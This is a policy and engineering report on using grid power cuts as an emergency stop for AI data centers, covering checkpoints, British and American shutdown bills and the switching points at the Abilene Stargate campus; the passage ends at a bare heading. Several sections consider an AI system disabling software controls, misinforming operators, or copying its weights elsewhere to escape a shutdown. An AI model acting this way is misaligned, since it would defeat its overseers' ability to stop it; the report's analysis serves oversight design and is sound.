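# Cutting grid power to AI data centers as an emergency stop

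## How a data center is powered and what a power cut would stop

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest campuses of the past two years are used mainly to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and one campus can draw as much electricity as a large city. An emergency stop is a government-ordered halt to computing at a data center, for instance because an AI system there has become dangerous and its developer cannot or will not shut it down. Cutting the data center's electricity supply is one way to carry out that order.

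Almost all existing emergency powers to disconnect customers are meant for electricity shortages, but an AI emergency could easily happen when electricity is plentiful. The equipment is a separate difficulty, because data center companies have spent heavily to make sure that a grid failure does not stop their servers.

### From the power plant to the chip

Power plants feed the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances. A substation at or near the data center campus lowers the voltage. Cables carry the power to each building, where more transformers reduce it to the few hundred volts that the equipment accepts. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries, and through distribution panels to the racks of servers. Power supplies in the racks convert it to the low-voltage direct current that chips use.

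Circuit breakers sit at almost every stage, and opening one cuts power to whatever depends on it. Large campuses usually have more than one feed, so fully disconnecting them means opening several breakers. The utility owns some of the breakers and the customer owns others, and the boundary differs from site to site.

Opening the utility's breakers cuts off only the grid supply. The UPS batteries then power the servers for seconds or minutes while backup generators, usually diesel, start up. Some campuses also have behind-the-meter generation, which means power plants, often gas turbines, on the customer's side of the utility meter. A site with enough of this generation can run as an island, without the grid, for as long as it has fuel and its machines keep running.

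The largest AI data centers can each draw more power than the city of San Diego does on average, which is about 800 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene at about 824 MW. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

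These figures are estimates of power capacity for computing hardware, excluding cooling. To get a facility's total, Epoch AI by default multiplies by 1.2 for companies such as Amazon, which would bring New Carlisle to roughly 1,240 MW. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's computing hardware could plausibly need anything from 740 to 1,450 MW, and the exact ranking is uncertain. The growth is clearer, with the record for computing capacity at one site doubling every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

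### Who runs the grid and who regulates it

In the United States, the utility delivers power to the customer and usually operates the connection. Its staff, or those of a separate transmission company, are normally the people who can open the breakers from the grid side.

A grid operator balances supply and demand across a region. PJM Interconnection does this for all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia, and ERCOT does it for most of Texas. Grid operators usually don't own the wires, so they work through other companies to disconnect customers. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), which dealt with a May heat wave, authorized PJM to "call upon its Transmission Owners and Electric Distribution Companies" to carry out the order.

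State utility commissions regulate retail service, including the terms on which a utility may cut off a customer. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets. FERC has most of the federal responsibility for the electricity system, but Congress gave the emergency powers to the Secretary of Energy in 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026).

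Those emergency powers come from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The Secretary may order temporary changes in the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity when demand jumps, when energy, equipment or fuel runs short, or for "other causes". The Congressional Research Service reads this as covering almost any temporary change in how the system operates, but says recent court decisions seem to narrow the Secretary's discretion over what counts as an emergency.

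The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the technical rules through mandatory reliability standards, which it writes under FERC's supervision. FERC can also order NERC to write new standards, and on July 16, 2026, it did so for what it calls computational loads (a load is a customer's draw on the grid or the customer itself). According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026), NERC must file new or modified standards and change its procedures so that it can register the entities responsible for these loads. FERC's order (2026) quotes NERC's own earlier call for "quick and decisive action". Until registration begins, the standards affect a data center mostly through the companies that serve it.

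All of this concerns supply, price and reliability. None of these bodies has the job of regulating what a customer computes.

### How operators cut demand in a shortage

Grid operators have a practiced routine for disconnecting customers involuntarily. It follows a NERC standard on emergency operations, EOP-011-4, which has applied since October 1, 2024. Texas RE, the regional body that oversees compliance in Texas, lists April 1, 2027 as the start date for the parts on automatic load shedding.

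The standard gives the main roles to two kinds of organization. A balancing authority keeps supply and demand equal from moment to moment. A reliability coordinator watches a wider area and has the highest authority over its safe operation. PJM is both. A balancing authority that is running short of power asks its reliability coordinator to declare an Energy Emergency Alert, which only the coordinator can do.

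At level 1, all available generation is in use and the operator is worried about its reserves. At level 2, the operator starts to manage demand. It can ask the public to use less power, and it calls on demand response, in which customers reduce their load on request in return for payment or better terms. At level 3 (EEA 3), firm customers, whose service the utility cuts only as a last resort, are losing power or are about to. Before asking for level 3, the balancing authority must have brought every available generator online and used its demand-side agreements. The coordinator can still go straight to level 3 if conditions require it.

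Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid working. When it is done manually, control-room staff instruct the companies that own the wires to open breakers on selected circuits. Relays can also open the breakers automatically when frequency or voltage falls too far. NERC's *EOP-011-4* (2026 copy) includes operator logs and voice recordings among the evidence it suggests transmission operators use to show compliance, which suggests that much of the manual process consists of people talking to each other.

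An AI emergency on a healthy grid would not fit this routine, because the balancing authority would have no shortage to report and the coordinator would have no basis for an alert. Operators also shed load to cut demand by a certain number of megawatts, not to disconnect a particular customer. The breakers and phone lines would still work, so the obstacle to using them against one campus is mainly legal.

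### What a training run loses

Training a model means adjusting its weights (or parameters), the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps across thousands of chips. The memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) and their host computers holds the current state of this work, and it loses its contents if the grid, batteries and generators all stop supplying power. Developers therefore save a copy of the state, called a checkpoint, at intervals to disks or solid-state drives, which keep their contents without power.

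*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if one machine fails, its neighbor may still hold a recent copy in memory. If a whole rack loses power, that copy is lost too, and only copies in remote durable storage remain.

The saved files are modest in size. Han and colleagues calculate that a common training setup needs 14 bytes per parameter for a full checkpoint and 2 bytes per parameter for the weights in the form used for computation. For a trillion-parameter model, that is 14 terabytes and 2 terabytes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports a similar measurement from a cluster in South Korea, where each save during the training of a 102-billion-parameter model wrote about 1,295 gigabytes, or 12.7 bytes per parameter.

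Developers store checkpoints in different places. The system in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) avoids remote storage and saves them to the memory and solid-state drives of the training machines and their peers. A total power loss would erase the copies in memory. Data already written to the drives would survive, but someone would have to restart those machines or remove the drives to use it.

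A power cut erases the training done since the last save. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that saves its state to remote storage every 100 steps. A step takes about 20 seconds, so the system saves roughly every 33 minutes. A cut just before a save would erase 33 minutes of work on each of 100,000 GPUs, or about 55,600 GPU-hours. A cut at a random moment would erase half that on average. The table compares this system with the Korean cluster, which trained on 480 GPUs and saved much less often. The figures for both are based on an assumed 90-day run.

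| | Meta's system | Lablup's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the run | 100,000 | 480 |
| Time between saves | 33 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Loss if power fails just before a save | 55,600 GPU-hours | 1,070 GPU-hours |
| Average loss | 27,800 GPU-hours | 470 GPU-hours |
| Average loss as a share of 90 days | 0.013% | 0.045% |

Both averages are very small. The one for Meta's system is a calculation, and the one for the Korean cluster is based on 23 sessions that ended abnormally and lost an average of 0.98 hours each.

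Large training runs have to be able to recover from interruptions because they fail so often. Salpekar and colleagues put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes for a run on 100,000 GPUs, and restarting the whole job takes Meta up to 10 minutes. *GoCkpt (2025)* mentions an earlier large run that restarted more than 105 times, with power outages among the causes. Recovery from a blackout would follow a similar procedure, in which the software loads the last checkpoint and continues from there. It would take longer than 10 minutes, though, because that figure assumes that most of the machines never lost power.

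A power cut therefore delays a training run but destroys very little. Each day without power prevents a 100,000-GPU run from doing 2.4 million GPU-hours of new work, more than eighty times the average loss of completed work. The delay ends when the power returns, but it could end sooner if the developer can reach the checkpoint from outside the data center and has enough suitable chips elsewhere, along with the training code and data.

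A partial power cut may not even pause a training run. Meta's system splits a training job among 10 to 20 replicas in different buildings, each a group of thousands of GPUs with its own copy of the model. When one replica fails, the others time out after about 60 seconds and continue without it. The system was designed to handle hardware failures, but it should also let a run continue at reduced speed if one building loses power.

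### Leaving the grid, stopping the servers, removing the model

"Pulling the plug" on an AI system may mean any of three results, and an order that achieves one can easily fail to achieve the others.

A utility can disconnect a data center from the grid by opening its breakers, and the change shows at the meter at once. Data centers also disconnect themselves. In July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led many of them to switch to backup power together, and PJM lost more than 3,000 MW of load, about 3% of its demand at the time, according to TechNews' *全球最大資料中心聚落出狀況！3 GW 用電瞬間消失，美國電網一度失衡* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on Reuters. Backup power is meant to keep servers running through such an event. The Department of Energy's order of May 2026 relied on the same equipment, letting PJM direct data centers to switch to their own generators before firm customers lost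 power. That is sensible in a shortage, but it would not work as an emergency stop because the computing would continue.

The servers stop only if the batteries run down and the generators and any on-site turbines also shut off, either because someone orders it or because the fuel runs out. That would stop a training run, at least temporarily, along with everything else running on the campus. A large data center may serve many users, and the company that controls the switches may not be the one whose model is the problem. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

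Making a model unavailable everywhere requires every working copy of its weights to be offline or out of reach. Cutting power to one campus does this only if no usable copy exists elsewhere. That could be true of a model still in training whose checkpoints have never left the site. It is unlikely for a model already in public use, because a developer can keep copies in many data centers and make new ones quickly. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would take about 27 minutes to transfer, and the full 14-terabyte checkpoint a little over three hours.

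## The British and American bills to shut down data centers in an AI emergency

Legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed shutdown powers for an AI emergency, rather than for an electricity shortage. The British proposal came first, as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act (also called the Lieu-Moran bill), followed on July 23, 2026.

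Britain had some warning that it lacked such a power. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, found that the government could not properly intervene in an AI crisis and relied heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

### What the British amendment would allow

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules that require operators of essential services to protect their computer systems, and extends them to data centers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, proposed a new clause, NC12, on "last-resort" powers. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a statement by a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, describes the clause as joint work with Sobel. Eleven other MPs signed it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

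*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations letting the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system that a data center uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a computer system covered by the bill has been compromised, that an AI system run from a data center caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, defense or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

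This test doesn't depend on the state of the grid, so a minister could act even when electricity is plentiful. But it may not cover a dangerous training run, because the AI system must be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to the organizations that provide essential services. A model still in training usually isn't, so it could fall outside the definition even if its developer had lost control of it.

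The compromise must also already exist. This condition may be easier to meet than it sounds, because the bill's definition of a compromise, given in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), includes anything that enables unauthorized access to a system. Still, NC12 probably does not do everything its supporters want. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argued that it would help if the government had reason to believe someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. But developing such an AI would not by itself meet the test.

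ControlAI also says the amendment may be the first legal definition of superintelligence. The words it quotes come from a list of topics for a six-monthly government report on what might cause AI emergencies, and they do not affect when a minister may order a shutdown.

Under NC12, regulations "may" confer the shutdown power, so a government that opposed the power could choose not to write them. If ministers did write them, the regulations would have to require data center operators to install shutdown equipment, maintain a secure channel for the minister's orders, and hold regular emergency exercises. These duties would apply to sites used for training as well as to those serving the public. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

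The preparation is probably the most valuable part of the proposal. Unlike the utility, the operator controls the batteries and generators, so it could install a switch that cuts the servers off from all power. But NC12 leaves the choice of equipment to the regulations, which could require only a software command.

An operator that broke the preparation rules would commit an offense. The regulations could then allow the minister, or a person the minister designates, to close the premises, turn systems off, or take any other action needed to control the risk. That wording may cover having the local network company disconnect the site, although NC12 never mentions electricity and does not use British ministers' existing emergency powers over it.

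However, the enforcement has a gap. The offense is breaking requirements set by the regulations, and the clause does not expressly list obeying a shutdown order as one of those requirements. Unless the regulations added that requirement, an operator could install the equipment, complete every drill and then refuse a real order, and the minister might have no clear grounds to step in.

Judges would become involved only after a minister had acted. The minister would have to give the operator written notice and explain its right to go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or order compensation. NC12 requires notice of "the action taken" as soon as reasonably practicable, although Computer Weekly describes a duty to give as much notice as possible of a proposed shutdown. Court review should come after an emergency stop, because a hearing beforehand could take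 longer than copying the model. The minister would also have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown, but NC12 sets no limit on how long one could last.

### The proposal in Parliament

The House of Commons debated NC12 on June 16, 2026, along with many other amendments. Sobel told MPs that most British data centers are in Greater London and that having them in the country allows the government to regulate them, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs rejected all three amendments they voted on that day, but they did not vote on NC12, the proposed shutdown power. The bill then passed without a formal vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

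In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding proposed a revised version, which is in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

| | NC12 in the Commons | Version in the Lords |
|---|---|---|
| What a minister could shut down | Data centers, or AI systems they use or deploy | Data centers, or AI systems deployed on a substantial scale |
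| Which AI systems could cause an emergency | Those available to many people in the UK or to essential services | The same, plus others operating from data centers |
| Who must prepare for a shutdown | Data center operators | Data center operators and AI providers |
| Maximum penalty for failing to prepare | Not specified | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

The second row partly closes the gap for unreleased models. If a model still in training broke into a hospital network, a minister could order the data center running it to be shut down. Including AI providers matters because a company that deploys a model may be able to withdraw it from many rented data centers at once, while the owner of one data center can stop only what runs there.

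The Lords version also contains a drafting error that would be easy to fix. It adds a subsection on penalties without renumbering the references that follow. If the clause became law as written, the duty to notify operators of their right to go to court would apply to the penalties instead of to the minister's power to step in.

The British government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reproduces a BBC report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly objected that switching off a model in Britain would give little protection against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

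This is a strong argument against relying on a British switch to protect Britain from AI in general, because the three largest AI campuses in Epoch AI's ranking are American and no British minister can disconnect them. It is a weaker argument against having a switch for British sites. If an AI system were attacking hospitals from a data center near London, other models running abroad would be no reason to leave that one running. Miotti's case for the amendment included this kind of attack. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported a more moderate criticism, that Britain should have emergency powers but also needs to depend less on foreign technology.

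The government's own amendments for the committee stage in the Lords would instead let ministers order providers of essential services to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's products if the products put national security at risk. The supplier could be anywhere in the world. Ministers could order a bank or a hospital to stop using a dangerous model, but the model would keep running and its other customers could keep using it.

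These orders would have to be necessary and proportionate, a test that NC12 lacks. Both houses would normally have to approve the regulations defining who can receive an order, but in urgent cases ministers could make them at once. They would then lapse after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless Parliament approved them.

On October 19 the government proposed another amendment meant to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says what seems to be the same amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. Those powers could help officials find a dangerous model, which they would have to do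 before using any kill switch.

Sobel has pursued a separate bill against developing superintelligent AI. The government will not support that bill either, although it is exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

The shutdown power had not become law by late November. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on November 24, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still before Parliament. In September, the BBC had judged the shutdown power unlikely to pass because the government opposed it.

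### Whom an American law would have to order

The Lieu-Moran bill raises the question of who should receive a shutdown order, which any American shutdown law has to settle. The developer is the obvious choice because it knows where its model is running and can withdraw it from every data center it uses. An order to the developer is also the most precise option, since it can leave other customers' work alone. But it fails when the developer has lost control of the system or refuses to stop it, which is the case that makes an emergency stop necessary.

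The data center's operator can shut down the generators and batteries as well as the grid supply. But the operator may not know what its customers are running, and it could face large claims for breach of contract if it cut off their computing without a clear legal duty to do so. The developer and the operator are often different companies, as at Colossus 1.

A utility can disconnect a data center without knowing anything about the model, and disconnecting customers is part of its ordinary work, but it controls only the grid connection. Section 202(c), the federal emergency power over electricity, applies mainly to the utility's side of the meter, and Congress did not write it with dangerous software in mind. A law that covered only the developer's own controls would not change this. An effective law would probably need to bind the developer, the data center operator and the utility, with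 the utility's breakers as the fallback if the other two fail to act.

### The case for using electricity

The main attraction of cutting power is that a large data center can't hide its need for electricity. A campus that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers, a substation and a grid connection, which requires technical studies and agreements with the utility. The utility therefore knows where the site is and roughly how much power it uses, and the government can find out. All of the equipment is also within some government's territory, whereas developers can copy a model in minutes and a company can move its headquarters abroad.

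Governments and utilities also have long experience deciding who gets electricity and on what terms, and they have occasionally singled out cryptocurrency mining. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate for businesses with at least 50 kilowatts of capacity devoted to mining. Hydro-Québec can make them cut their demand to 5% of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Kazakhstan's grid company cut off power to the country's miners during a shortage in 2022.

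These measures were responses to pressure on the grid. They are good evidence that a utility can treat one type of computing differently, but they are little help in working out how anyone would decide that a particular model is dangerous. Utilities have no expertise in judging this and should not be asked to acquire it. A body with that expertise, such as an AI safety institute or a cybersecurity agency, would have to decide and pass the order to the utility.

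The argument for a power cut that is most specific to AI is that it does not depend on what the model does. Most other controls, such as monitoring, access permissions and the programs that start and stop jobs, are software, and they often run on the same network as the model. A capable system that had broken into that network could disable several of them together, or give its operators false information about what it was doing, but it could not keep a server running without electricity. So a power cut is useful even if it is cruder, because it is less likely to fail at the same time as the software controls and for the same reason.

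It might also make it harder for an AI system to escape in the first place. A system that depended on one campus would have to secure another place to run before doing anything that might lead people to disconnect it. The preparations would take time and might be detected. This is speculative, and expecting a power cut could instead give a system a reason to copy itself early.

### The objections

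The most serious objection is that a widely used model probably runs in several regions, so cutting power to one campus would not stop it. The usual reply is to disconnect every listed site at the same time. That could work against a developer that needs huge clusters to train a model or serve millions of users, as long as the sites are in countries willing to act. Even a partial shutdown would reduce the number of copies that could run at once.

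The reply is much less convincing for a single stolen or escaped copy. A trillion-parameter model's 2 terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Running the model takes some additional memory, but the installation would still need only tens of kilowatts. No utility would notice such a load, let alone identify it as an AI emergency, so control over electricity gives a government leverage over very large AI operations but almost none over small ones.

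Shutting down a data center could also harm its other users, since one site may serve hospitals, banks and phone companies. Sobel quoted the government's view that data centers "underpin almost all economic activity". A shutdown could therefore cause some of the large-scale disruption that the British proposal is meant to prevent. NC12 does not require the minister to weigh one harm against the other, although the High Court could order compensation later.

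Operators could reduce the damage by recording in advance which services run in which halls and putting the essential ones on separate circuits. Campuses built only for training should be easier to disconnect, since they have fewer outside users. A policy of sparing buildings that host essential services would need safeguards, because companies could place some of those services next to their most powerful models to avoid being cut off.

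A hostile government or criminal might also learn to use a shutdown switch that a minister can operate remotely, and an AI system might try to disable it. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the system designed to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant safely. Westminster Brief reported that during the debate on NC12, other MPs worried about kill switches hidden in Chinese-made buses and other imported devices.

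A manual switch would be safer than a remote one because no one could trigger it over the internet. Trained staff could open the breakers by hand after confirming the order through two independent channels. It would also be slower, since staff have to be on site, recognize the order and be willing to follow it, so the drills in NC12 matter as much as the equipment. The government might still be tempted to use a manual switch against a company or website it disliked. NC12 sets no time limit on each order, and adding one would help limit such abuse.

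Finally, the cut may come too late. In the two hours' notice that Hydro-Québec gives cryptocurrency miners, a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send about 9 terabytes, or four complete copies of such a model's weights. An emergency stop would have to come without warning, and officials would have to agree on the grounds for it well before they needed it. NC12 makes a late decision more likely because it allows the minister to act only after a compromise has occurred.

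A late power cut could still end an attack that depends on computers at that site, and would stop further training there. If the main worry is that the model will escape, the operator should disconnect the site's data links first. This can be quicker than shutting down several sources of power, and it preserves the contents of the servers' memory, which investigators may need to work out what the system did and whether it had copied itself elsewhere.

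## Where the Stargate campus in Abilene can be disconnected, and by whom

An order to cut the power has to reach someone who can open the right breakers, and on a large campus those breakers belong to several companies. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which provides computing for OpenAI, is one such campus. It has eight buildings, each with about 103 MW of computing hardware. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two came into use around the start of November 2026. The grid connections can deliver 1,200 MW, enough to also power cooling and other equipment.

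### Who owns what

Lancium, an energy infrastructure company, owns the land and leases part of it to Crusoe, a data center developer. The city's economic development agency, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), said in a statement on the campus's expansion that Lancium had developed a 200 MW substation there and was building a 1,000 MW one. Lancium also owns the electrical infrastructure, according to a trade directory entry, Baxtel's *Lancium*.

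Crusoe originally planned to own the data center, according to Expansion Solutions' *Crusoe to Build Data Center Outside Abilene, Texas*. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two* later described a joint venture of Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, so the venture probably owns the buildings. Oracle owns the chips inside them, which OpenAI uses.

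The campus's utility is AEP Texas, part of American Electric Power (AEP). AEP and ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, approved the campus's full 1,200 MW, according to Lancium's *765 kV* (2025), a filing with the state utility commission. But in most of Texas, the company that sells a customer electricity doesn't own the wires. In a presentation about Abilene, Lancium (2025) listed "retail electric provider" among its services, so it may also sell the tenants their electricity. An order addressed to the campus's "electricity supplier" could therefore go to Lancium, the landlord, instead of AEP.

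Both Lancium documents show a 360 MW gas plant on site, but neither names its owner or operator, though the presentation describes developing gas generation as part of Lancium's business. The plant looked complete in satellite images from March 2026, according to Epoch AI. At full output it could supply a little over two of the eight buildings. The presentation also lists a battery that could deliver 1,000 MW for four hours, but does not make clear whether it had been built. Whoever runs the plant and any battery would also have to receive a shutdown order.

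### The four places to cut power

None of these documents describes who operates the switches at Abilene. The best available guide is American Electric Power's *Requirements for Connection of New Facilities or Changes to Existing Facilities* (2025), the general rules for connecting to AEP's transmission network. This edition took effect on December 31, 2025, twelve days after the first transformer in the larger substation went live, so an earlier edition may have governed that connection. AEP's agreement with Lancium may contain special terms.

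The table combines these rules with the ownership at Abilene and, for the equipment inside the campus, with common industry practice.

| Disconnection point | Likely owner at Abilene | Who may operate it | Can it be opened remotely? | What loses grid power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's switching station | AEP | AEP's dispatch center | Yes, with few exceptions | Everything on that connection |
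| Campus substation | Lancium | Lancium or its contractor | Usually, by the customer | Anything from one transformer's load to the whole substation's |
| Medium-voltage feeders | Lancium or the buildings' owner | The owner's staff | Often | A building or part of one |
| Building switchgear | The buildings' owner | The building operator, probably Crusoe | Varies | A hall or a group of racks |

The utility's lines meet the customer's at the switching station. AEP requires circuit breakers for connections at 200 kilovolts (kV) or more, which would include the larger Abilene substation, at 345 kV. For lower voltages, such as the smaller substation's 138 kV, AEP requires at least a motor-operated disconnect switch that it can control remotely. A breaker can interrupt the full current of a large load. A disconnect switch is mainly used to make a visible gap in a circuit after a breaker has stopped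 the current, and opening one under heavy load can cause a dangerous arc.

AEP also requires unrestricted access to any of its connection equipment on a customer's property, so a crew could operate the equipment by hand if the remote controls failed.

AEP's rules make the customer responsible for the breakers, protection and controls at the campus substation. The first device on the customer's side must be a switch that staff can lock open and that leaves a visible gap. AEP may include this switch in its own switching procedures, but it does not operate customers' equipment without a special agreement. AEP normally receives live data on whether the customer's main breakers are open, so it could tell whether Lancium had obeyed an order to open them, but it could not open them itself.

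The public documents do not make clear who runs the Abilene substation day to day. Lancium and Crusoe are planning another campus in Childress County, where Lancium will manage the energy infrastructure and Crusoe will operate the data center, according to EnergyCapital. They probably divide the work similarly at Abilene.

Medium-voltage feeders carry power from the substation to the buildings, typically at tens of thousands of volts. A 34.5 kV feeder carrying 1,000 amps delivers about 60 MW. Each Abilene building's share of the campus's capacity is 150 MW, so each building would need at least three feeders of that size, and opening one breaker would probably not disconnect the building.

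Inside each building, switchgear divides the power among the halls. Opening a breaker upstream of the UPS batteries only triggers the backup power, but opening one between the batteries and the servers stops those servers at once, even if the grid or generators are still supplying power. This is the most direct way to stop the computing, but it involves many breakers and requires the cooperation of someone inside the campus.

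### Why ownership matters

AEP can disconnect the campus without entering it or asking anyone there for help. This makes AEP the obvious choice if Lancium or Crusoe refuses to act, or if an AI system has taken over the building controls. But AEP can only cut off a whole connection, so it cannot disconnect one building and leave the others running, or shut off the servers and keep the cooling and fire protection on.

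Lancium and Crusoe can cut power much more selectively than AEP because they can open individual feeders. AEP could do this too if it owned the campus substation, as utilities do at some sites, but at Abilene that control seems to belong to the customer.

The difference will matter more as the site gains users. Crusoe is building an expansion next door for Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that it will have 672 MW of computing hardware in late 2027. If the expansion shares a utility connection with the Stargate buildings, cutting power at AEP's switching station over a problem with an OpenAI model could also stop Microsoft's work.

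Lancium also has commercial reasons to be careful. It would be disconnecting its own customers, and Nvidia, which makes the chips on the campus, invested in Lancium in 2026, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Lancium on Partnership with NVIDIA* (2026). A short shutdown might cost Lancium little directly, though, because its tenants pay for their share of the capacity whether they use it or not. Lancium and AEP would probably both want a clear legal order before they acted.

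### Why one switch may not be enough

Redundant feeds protect the servers from a single failure, but they also make it harder to cut the power deliberately, because someone has to disconnect every feed.

The Abilene campus has two substations, one of 200 MW and one of 1,000 MW, which together supply its full 1,200 MW. Lancium calls them "highly interconnected". Disconnecting only the larger one would leave up to 200 MW. If the campus could send all of that to its buildings in the usual proportions, it could run about a sixth of its hardware. That is equivalent to about 170,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, still a very large cluster.

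The larger substation has a spare transformer in service and a transfer bus, a set of conductors for moving load from one transformer to another, according to *Abilene Data Center Development* by Mortenson, the contractor that built both substations. This equipment lets staff replace a transformer with little downtime, but it also means that disconnecting one transformer may only move its load to another.

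Utilities build redundancy into their side as well. A looped connection can receive power from two or more directions, so opening the line at one end leaves it live from the other. In a ring bus, a common design, the breakers form a closed loop and each customer's line connects between two of them, so both must open to cut power to the line. A dispatcher therefore needs an up-to-date diagram and a complete list of breakers.

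Each additional breaker also adds a possible failure. If a cut required four breakers, and each had an independent 99% chance of opening on command, all four would open about 96% of the time. If one stuck, the utility could usually open the next breakers along the line, but this might cut off other customers.

Utilities also design many of their breakers to close again automatically after a fault, because most faults on overhead lines are brief. AEP's typical delay before reclosing at 345 kV is 0.4 seconds (24 cycles). A deliberate command to open a breaker does not normally trigger reclosing, but staff should still disable automatic reclosing before they treat the line as disconnected.

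AEP requires customers with on-site generators to separate from its network immediately when its supply fails. Otherwise their generators could energize a line that repair crews believe is dead, or be damaged when AEP restores the supply. A utility cut therefore prompts a campus with enough generation to isolate itself and keep running on its own power.

### From the order to a dead line

AEP's published requirements don't include a timetable for disconnecting a customer on a government's orders. The times below are rough estimates based on ordinary utility practice, and they assume AEP has no plan ready.

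1. **Confirm the order (5 to 15 minutes).** AEP's dispatch center receives the instruction and checks that it is genuine. If AEP's lawyers first had to work out whether it was binding, this could take hours. Texas's Senate Bill 6 has a disconnection rule for large customers, but it is for electricity shortages.
2. **Plan the switching (10 to 30 minutes).** A dispatcher identifies every connection to the campus and writes a switching order, which lists the breakers and the sequence for opening them. A second person checks it.
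3. **Notify the others (5 to 10 minutes).** The dispatcher tells ERCOT, because losing hundreds of megawatts at once can disturb the wider grid. The dispatcher would normally warn the campus too, so that its staff could reduce the load gradually, but the order might forbid this if a warning could help the AI system or its developer evade the shutdown.
4. **Open the breakers (1 to 2 minutes).** The dispatcher sends the commands remotely. Each breaker interrupts the current in a fraction of a second, and most of the time goes on working through the list.
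5. **Check the readings (about 1 minute).** The dispatcher confirms that every breaker shows as open and that the current and voltage on the customer's lines have fallen to zero.
6. **Secure the line (30 minutes to several hours).** A crew travels to the site, opens the disconnect switches and locks them. They test the line for voltage and then connect it to the ground, so that it cannot become live while people work on it.

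Grid power would therefore go off after roughly 20 minutes to an hour. The last step isn't needed to cut the power, but it prevents anyone from restoring it remotely.

Almost all of the delay comes from people checking and planning, and much of that work can be done in advance. If AEP had a tested switching order for the campus and knew which officials could invoke it, the power could probably be off in less than ten minutes. That could matter because copying a very large model's weights to another site may take less than half an hour. For comparison, AEP asks customers for at least 30 days' notice of planned equipment outages.

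AEP's meters could not show whether the servers had stopped, because the campus might be running on its own generators. AEP may require live data from large on-site plants that normally run alongside the grid, so it might see the gas plant's output. It is less likely to have data from diesel generators that run only when the grid is disconnected. Someone on the campus would have to check those, or the government would have to rely on what the operator told it.

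## The 2026 federal emergency orders on data center power

The May 2026 order that let PJM switch data centers to their own generators was one of a series that the Department of Energy began issuing in January. The orders show how quickly the federal government can intervene in a data center's power supply, although none was meant to stop computing. They rest on a law that a future government might try to use against a dangerous AI system.

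### What section 202(c) allows

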